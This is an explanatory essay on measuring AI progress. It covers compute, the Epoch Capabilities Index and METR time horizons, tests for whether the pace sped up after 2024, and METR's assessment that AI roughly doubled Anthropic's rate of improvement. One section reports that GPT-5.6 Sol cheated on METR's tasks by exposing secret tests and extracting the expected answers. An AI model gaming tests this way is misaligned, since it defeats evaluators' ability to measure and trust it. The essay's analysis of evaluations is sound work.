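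The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Counting the failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical skilled people by as much as people usually differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of up to 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so these errors matter much more for estimating what a model can do today than for estimating how fast models are improving.

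Other problems do affect the rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

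A model's 50% horizon can even fall when the model passes more tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that if we edit Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task it had failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the horizons greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle at work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier, and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is good evidence against reading "16 hours" as "two days of an employee's work", but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

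### The decade in one table

The table below compares the measures. The compute column is calculated by setting 2016 to 1 and assuming compute grows three- to fourfold every year.

| Date | Training compute (2016 = 1) | Older tests | Best ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | SQuAD 51 | no series | no series |
| 2018 | 9 to 16 | SQuAD 93 | no series | no series |
| 2019 | 27 to 64 | – | no series | a few seconds (GPT-2) |
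| 2020 | 81 to 256 | MMLU 44% | no series | seconds |
| 2023 | 2,200 to 16,000 | MMLU 86% | 126 (GPT-4) | about 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | 6,600 to 66,000 | – | 143 (o1) | 41 minutes |
| End of 2025 | 20,000 to 260,000 | – | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4 hours 53 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | 59,000 to 1,050,000 | – | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The horizons come from different editions of METR's estimates, which can differ by about a fifth. The value for the end of 2025 is higher than Transformer's 2 hours 53 minutes because Transformer's comparison did not include Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, but the two newer models in Hong's test have since passed it.

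No continuous capability series goes back further than 2019, so descriptions of 2016 to 2018 have to rely on compute, or on tests like SQuAD that cover one skill and ended long ago. For 2019 to 2022 the only series is the time horizon, which rests on a handful of weak models and very short tasks. Two general series are available only from 2023. Nobody can therefore use a single capability series to test a claim such as "AI progress was faster in 2021–26 than in 2016–21".

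### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis objects to all of these measures because none has a proper unit. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. We can't be sure this is true of an index of capability. If three successive models score 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI, each is better than the last, but the second improvement may be larger or smaller than the first. This matters because we have to compare the sizes of two improvements to say that progress has sped up.

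The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of scale matters. On the ECI it was an unremarkable 5 points, from 150 to 155. Lewis gives the models' 50% horizons as 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in doublings, the gain was about 1.3, which is also unremarkable. Measured in minutes, it was 426, more than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis thinks this last conclusion is absurd, and it's hard to disagree. He suspects that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so a model's steady improvement looks explosive when measured in minutes.

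Lewis argues that the ECI's points are equal only because its formula makes them so, which makes its straighter line a weaker reason to trust it. The S-shaped curve assumes that going from 27% to 50% is the same gain as going from 50% to 73%, on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well (it explained 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4% for the S-shaped curve), so the data alone can't show which is right.

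He also worries that the benchmarks change along with the models. People write new benchmarks to separate the models they have at the time. If both the tests and the models after 2024 concentrate on reasoning, a model may climb the index faster partly because the tests now suit it. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is consistent with this explanation. He admits that the result would also be consistent with the index being right and the newer benchmarks separating models more sharply. METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, so the ECI and the time horizon could both show a false acceleration at about the same date.

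The best reply is that an ECI point does have a meaning, though a narrower one than "capability". Under Epoch's formula, 10 more points multiply the odds of success on WeirdML by about 2.2 and on ARC-AGI by about 8, wherever on the scale the model starts. This is a claim about test results that can be checked. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims little more. It says that equal steps should "in theory" be equally impressive, and warns that other things people care about may not follow the same straight line. The choice of curve also matters little to the broad picture. Lewis himself says that a different one would only shift small gaps between neighbouring models.

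Even measuring temperature required some choices, as one reader of Lewis's essay pointed out. Different thermometers agree only at the points where someone has calibrated them to agree, and a degree is much harder to remove near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists settled on a scale because it helped them make predictions. By that standard, the ECI is worth using if it predicts how models will do on tests they haven't yet taken.

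This reply works for statements like "the index rose by more this year than last year", but not for "AI is twice as capable as a year ago", which has no clear meaning on any of these scales. It also doesn't resolve the worry about changing tests. The way to address that is to give old and new models the same tasks.

Lewis prefers economic measures such as revenue, because dollars are a clear unit and people care about them directly. But revenue depends on prices, marketing and which companies are growing, and it lags behind what the models can do. Another reader said that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its trend, it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

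### Match the measure to the claim

A good measure uses the same unit as the claim and covers the same years, and the best models score in the middle of its range during those years. If no measure meets all three conditions, the claim has to become narrower.

"Models can do longer programming tasks than last year" is a claim about the time horizon, and the person making it should say whether they mean 50% or 80% success. "Frontier models in general are improving faster" needs the ECI, because the time horizon covers little besides software and a single benchmark covers even less. A second measure that shares few tests with the first would be a good check on the result. "Companies are putting far more into each model than in 2016" is about training compute, which can support it over the whole decade. "AI is far better at language than in 2016" needs only a comparison of old and new models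 on the same old tests, because it isn't a claim about how large the steps were. A claim about jobs or productivity needs data on those outcomes.

A claim that progress on the time horizon has sped up should be based on a shorter doubling time, because the hours gained each year rise even when the doubling time stays the same.

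## Test whether the pace has changed

A change of pace appears as a bend in a chart of record scores against model release dates. The chart needs a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line, with the ECI in points and the time horizon in doublings. If progress has been steady, one straight line passes close to all the records. If it has sped up, two lines that meet at a break fit better, and the later one is steeper. The chart should include only records, because companies also release small, cheap models, and a month full of those would otherwise look like a slowdown.

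Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, because the analyst has another slope and a break date to adjust. These can fit chance ups and downs as easily as a real change, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed. A fairer test is to hide the latest scores, fit both versions to the rest, and see which comes closer to the hidden scores.

Suppose the best scores in six successive years are 100, 104, 108, 112, 120 and 128. A single line fitted to all six rises by about 5.5 points a year and predicts 131 for the seventh year. Two lines that meet at the fourth score rise by 4 points a year and then by 8, and predict 136. If the seventh score is 135, the two lines are off by 1 point and the single line by 4, which favours a change of pace. If it is 131, the faster rise was probably a lucky year or two. One hidden score is weak evidence either way, and repeating the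 test with several cut-off dates would give stronger evidence.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most thorough test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that the researchers built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a later version of WeirdML.

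The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line that could break, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that bent upwards continuously. The most extreme of those five was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date and so has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

They fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off, June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months, a period they had chosen in advance. Then they added one more record, fitted the curves again and repeated the measurement. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in a value for every day so that a period with many releases would not count for more. Finally, they checked whether leaving out a single record changed which curve predicted best.

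The evidence for a faster pace was strong on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several continuously bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress is now growing.

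WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that companies have recently trained their models to do. The pace may also have changed without being detected, because only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of faster improvement on mathematics and programming tests than of faster improvement at everything.

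### How strong is the evidence for a break in the ECI?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked only for a single break in the trend, using 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the acceleration could have been anywhere from modest to very large.

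The researchers compared one line with two by means of two standard scores that penalise complicated curves. Apart from a constant, they are

AIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of records and k is the number of quantities that the analyst fits. A single line has two such quantities. Two joined lines have four, because they add a slope and a break date. Lower scores are better. With 17 records, the two extra quantities cost 4 points on AIC and 5.7 on BIC, and the two lines fitted so much more closely that they won anyway, by 43.6 to 48.8 on AIC and by 47.0 to 50.4 on BIC. A lead of d points corresponds to odds of e^(d/2), so AIC favours the break by about 13.5 to 1 and BIC by a little under 6 to 1.

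That is decent but not overwhelming evidence from 17 points. When the researchers resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better on AIC about 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time.

The 90% interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning models came out in September. The estimated date is probably too early because this analysis forced the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in late 2024, joined lines could reach the new level only by starting the steeper climb before the jump happened.

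In September 2026 Epoch AI repeated the work with newer data and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The record score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among other models, it had risen by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

### Calculate the rates yourself

You can estimate both rates by hand: take two record models and divide the difference in their scores by the years between them. In the data from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. That is a gain of 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. For the later period, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of 23.3 points in 1.71 years, or 13.6 points a year.

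A fit to all the records gives a speedup of less than twofold, compared with the apparent fourfold speedup between these two rates. The difference comes from choosing GPT-4 as the starting point. The table shows how the first rate changes with the starting model when Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at the end.

| Starting model | Released | ECI | Points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 8.3 |
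| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 |

GPT-4 was a big improvement on earlier models, and clearly better ones took more than a year to appear. A period that starts with GPT-4 includes that slow stretch but leaves out the jump to GPT-4 itself.

Starting the line at Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4, gives a rate almost five times as high and would make the later rate look like a slowdown. LLaMA-65B is a bad starting point because GPT-3.5 had scored higher a year earlier. But the current index starts in 2023, so a program that picks out record scores would include LLaMA-65B's. Epoch AI avoided this by starting its line at GPT-4, which it judged to be the first true frontier model in the data.

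Measurement error also affects the estimated rate of progress. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. The rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about 7 points a year if GPT-4's true score were 121, and zero if it were 130.

The later rate depends much less on which model we start from. It is 14.9 points a year up to GPT-6 Astra whether we start from o1-mini in September 2024 or GPT-5 in August 2025. So we know fairly well how fast the index has risen since late 2024, and most of the uncertainty about how much it sped up comes from the years before.

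### METR's three doubling times

People quote several doubling times for METR's time horizon, from seven months down to three, but putting them in order doesn't by itself show that progress keeps getting faster. In January, METR (2026) published most of them together when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks.

| Models in the calculation | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
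|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods in this table overlap, so the average doubling time can keep falling from row to row even if the pace changed only once. The models since 2024 are also in the other two rows, where older and slower years dilute their effect. Suppose a horizon doubles every 8 months for four years and then every 4 months for two years. Over all six years it doubles twelve times, or once every 6 months on average. The average is 4.8 months over the last three years and 4 months over the last two.

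The start date has a strong effect here too. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years after that. The horizon doubled every 151 days if measured from the March version, but every 116 days if measured from the November version, because the later start leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely grew.

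Comparing periods that don't overlap is a better test. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reported a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point, compared with roughly 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. But each yearly figure depends on only a few models.

The table also shows that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed its tasks, even though the models hadn't changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower scores for old models and higher scores for new ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers them an improvement,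 but anyone who compares a doubling time from 2025 with one from 2026 needs to check that both use the same tasks.

Some corrections change models' measured time horizons much more than the rate at which those horizons grow. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical mistake. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. Because GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are six and a half doublings apart, the doubling time would lengthen by only about 5%.

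### One step up, or a rate that keeps rising?

"Progress accelerated in 2024" could mean three things. Models might have jumped to a higher level and then kept improving at the old pace. They might have switched to a faster but steady pace. Or the pace might have been rising ever since. Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on which is right.

Epoch AI's fitted lines let us separate the jump from the change of pace. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.7, so the jump was about 4.6 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old rate had continued after the jump, the record would have been around 150 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which a jump alone can't explain. However, the figure of 150 assumes that models without the new training methods would have kept improving as before.

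Whether the pace has risen further since 2024 is harder to tell, because the answer depends on which models we compare. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is almost the same rate. But if we start at o1 and split the period at GPT-5.2 Pro, the rate goes from 12.6 points a year to 15.0, which looks like another acceleration. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155 has a 90% interval from 153 to 157. If its true score was 157, the two rates become about 15 and 12, which would be a slowdown. Two years of data aren't enough to detect a gradual rise of this size.

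GPT-6 Astra also provides a test of the September line, which was fitted without it. The newest model used in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from June. Extended to 3 September, the line predicts 165.3 for the next record, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the prediction. Its score comes from a slightly later edition of the index, and scores can shift by about a point between editions, but a shift of that size would not take it outside the interval. Newer models have since passed it, so the check will be worth repeating with their scores.

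In the spring there was some reason to suspect a second break. According to Todd, Anthropic's own index suggested that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put the model's ECI score at about 161, compared with about 159.5 on the trend line for early April, a difference well within the normal scatter. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and pointed out that a single model hardly changes the best estimate of a trend.

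All this concerns models that the public can use. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues, someone who looks only at public models can make a case for one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that reading fails once METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models come in. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

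METR's series is less helpful for this question. METR's own comparison of curves, described in its time-horizon tracker, favoured steady doubling over a hyperbola, but it included models only up to March 2025. Newsroom America describes the November results of Kinniment and colleagues as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, which does not suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking.

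### When the time horizon stops working

A test for a change of pace depends heavily on the newest data points, which are the least reliable ones for the time horizon. Even the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228. METR had timed people on five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

An earlier result had the same shortage of long tasks, at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. Only 14 samples fell between one and four hours, so a few tasks of a different kind could have considerably changed the best result of early 2025.

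With so few tasks, the intervals are very wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 89-day rate. One of METR's main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

In June, cheating made the measurement fail altogether. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

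METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the measurement to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

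The choice greatly affects any estimate of the pace. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, came out five months before GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Implied pace since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | no progress |
| Left out | 71 hours | doubling every 2 months |
| Success | over 270 hours | doubling every 5 weeks or faster |

So the same test runs can make it look as if progress has stopped or become far faster than ever before. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score of 161 supports that judgment, since two models that were already out had scored slightly higher.

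When this happens, it is best to leave the point out of the trend and look at another measure. Picking the middle figure, 71 hours, as a compromise would be a mistake because it has the widest interval and the least data.

### Did the pace really change in 2024?

Epoch AI found a break in METR's series in October 2024, after which progress was about 40% faster. A second measure also sped up that year, but agreement between the two is weak evidence if they share a fault, and Lewis's worry about changing tests applies to both.

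Another problem with the time horizon is that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take about 2 minutes, as Fithian found. The best models' horizons crossed that range between 2023 and late 2024, so they could have risen quickly then without an unusual amount of improvement.

We can check how much this matters by starting the calculation after the easy stretch. On the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November. The horizon therefore doubled every 113 days, still much faster than the old rate of once every seven months. So the easy stretch can't explain the speed of 2025, though it may have exaggerated that of 2024.

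Other tests also make it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the fast pace. In 2025, METR estimated horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and a separate set of programming problems, and found that they doubled every two to six months. But answers in all these subjects are easy to check, so the results don't show that progress was equally fast elsewhere.

Of Epoch's four measures, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It is also the only one that comes from a single test, so a changing mix of benchmarks can't distort it. We would expect this result if the changing mix had caused the apparent acceleration in the other three. But we would also expect it if reinforcement learning had mostly improved skills that WeirdML doesn't reward, and a year of early data is too little to decide between the two explanations. On balance, a real speed-up in mathematics and programming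 seems much more likely than a pure artefact, but it could easily be smaller than the headline figure of 90%.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the people who set METR's human times as an extremely small and biased sample. This is a fair objection to a statement like "models can do 12-hour tasks", but ErnestScribbler's check suggests that it matters much less for a doubling time. It would matter more if the testers' times were less accurate for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible given how few long tasks anyone has timed.

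### Does the faster pace hold at 80% success?

Most of the figures above are for 50% success, and a model that fails half the time is of limited use for many jobs. METR's tracker describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar, but that doesn't hold for the newest models in Metavert's table.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
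| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by 6%. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% chart showed stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Todd also found Claude Opus 4.6 on trend at 80%, or slightly below.

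Much of the gap may be noise in the 50% figure, which a few failures on short tasks can push up, as Lewis found for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is also imprecise, with an interval of 27 to 170 minutes for the same model. It is therefore not safe to claim that the pace changed in early 2026 if the change appears at only one of the two success rates. The case for a change in 2024 doesn't depend on this comparison, because the ECI doesn't use a fixed success rate.

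### Will the faster pace last?

A real change in pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that the pace of progress roughly doubled but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had spent little on reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could multiply that spending many times over without much effect on their total budget for computing power. Once that spending makes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

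The gain would not disappear if this happened. Over two years, doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven adds about 3.4 doublings, making models' horizons about ten times as long as they would have been. If the old pace then returned, the chart would run parallel to the old line but about two years ahead of it.

The ECI shows no sign of the slowdown so far. It rose as fast between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as in the year before. If the old rate of 6 points a year had returned after GPT-5, the record in September 2026 would have been about 156 instead of 166. The prediction could still be right, because it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027. Scores from the first half of that year should be a much better test. If the record rises by about 7 points in those six months, the faster pace has lasted, and if it rises by only 3, the old one has probably returned.

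## Find out how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself

AI companies can make their models improve faster mainly by using more compute, hiring more researchers, finding better methods, or having their existing models do some of the research. Companies usually change several of these at once, and a chart of benchmark scores looks the same whichever one is responsible.

To explain why AI progress sped up, we can look for an input that began to grow faster shortly before the scores did. Training compute has grown steadily, three- to fourfold a year, for a long time. That helps explain why models keep improving, but it doesn't explain well why they started to improve twice as fast.

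The cause matters because it affects how long the faster pace will last. A company that doubles its research staff speeds up once and has to hire again to speed up further. Faster growth in compute lasts as long as someone pays for it. A new method may produce a burst of progress that fades once companies have applied it everywhere. Epoch AI traced the speed-up in public models to reasoning models, which are a new method of this kind, and that speed-up could have happened without AI doing any research. Help from AI is different because it produces a better AI, which may help more in building the next one.

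Even then, progress won't necessarily keep speeding up. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each new model makes its researchers 20% faster than the last one did. The next three models take 5, 4.2 and 3.5 months. But improvements often get harder to find. If each model also requires 20% more research than the one before, the two effects cancel out and every model takes six months. If it requires 30% more, the next two take 6.5 and 7 months, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time.

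### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about causes comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

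METR's access went well beyond what outsiders normally get. The list thezvi quotes includes records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, which staff were responsible for which advances, how much code research teams produced and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

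METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if it is clear in advance what counts as success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence for this comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

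An unreleased model has no release date, so one date METR used to place models on a timeline was the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. Released and unreleased models both have such a date, and using it also avoids the distortions that release timing can cause.

METR found that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

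### How certain is the doubling?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models, as Brinsa points out. The result also depends on how METR assumed the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Central figure | Range |
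|---|---|---|
| AECI, allowing for errors in model scores | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The figure of 1.4 is a good reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

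The first explanation matters because a low starting rate inflates a speed-up, as it did when the ECI calculation started from GPT-4. If a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier rate was low because of a run of bad luck, and the normal rate was 13, the factor is less than 1.5.

METR said its estimate might be too high, in part because an early growth rate was unusually low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the first part of the assessment, gives two other reasons. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thought. The estimate might instead be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, further automation of research could add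 to the pace, and the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Anthropic published lower estimates before METR did. According to thezvi, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card (the technical report published alongside a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. These figures and METR's are mostly estimates of the same change, made with different amounts of data, so they don't show the speed-up itself growing from month to month. The 1.5 is a lower limit, and METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

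Anthropic's public statements were also more confident than its private ones. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company said the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

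The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was more precise than the evidence allowed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

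### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence.

The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It bears much more directly on what caused the speed-up than benchmark scores do. An outsider can partly examine the case for a doubling, but has to trust METR on most of the case that AI caused it.

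Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but a weaker one against showing them to a second group of evaluators, who could report whether they agree with METR. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

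METR has some reasons to be careful about what it says. It takes no payment for its work and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

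Its team was not unanimous either. Most of those who worked on the assessment thought the pace had about doubled, but some disagreed.

### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. Anthropic still needed a great deal of compute to train these models, and the old rate of progress probably depended on compute continuing to grow.

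The remaining possible causes are staff, methods and AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number. At least one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra pace, not its share of all Anthropic's research. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, the extra is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI's help, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true speed-up is only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

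The 80% also applies only to October 2026. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. The AECI figure of 1.9 covers the whole year, so multiplying it by 80% would overstate AI's contribution in the early months.

This timing is some evidence for METR's account. If hiring or a new method had been the main cause throughout, we might expect its effect to fade over the year, unless the company kept hiring faster or finding such methods. METR initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and depend on compute. Such an acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. AI's contribution to research is an obvious candidate, but so much evidence is missing that outsiders can't rule out a combination of smaller causes.

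So far, AI has contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make very important contributions to the central parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view.

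### Why 12 times the productivity isn't 12 times the progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates for their own work. In October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where people voted with emojis. Infobae reports that people put little effort into such answers, and that a speed-up in one person's work is not the same as a speed-up of the whole company.

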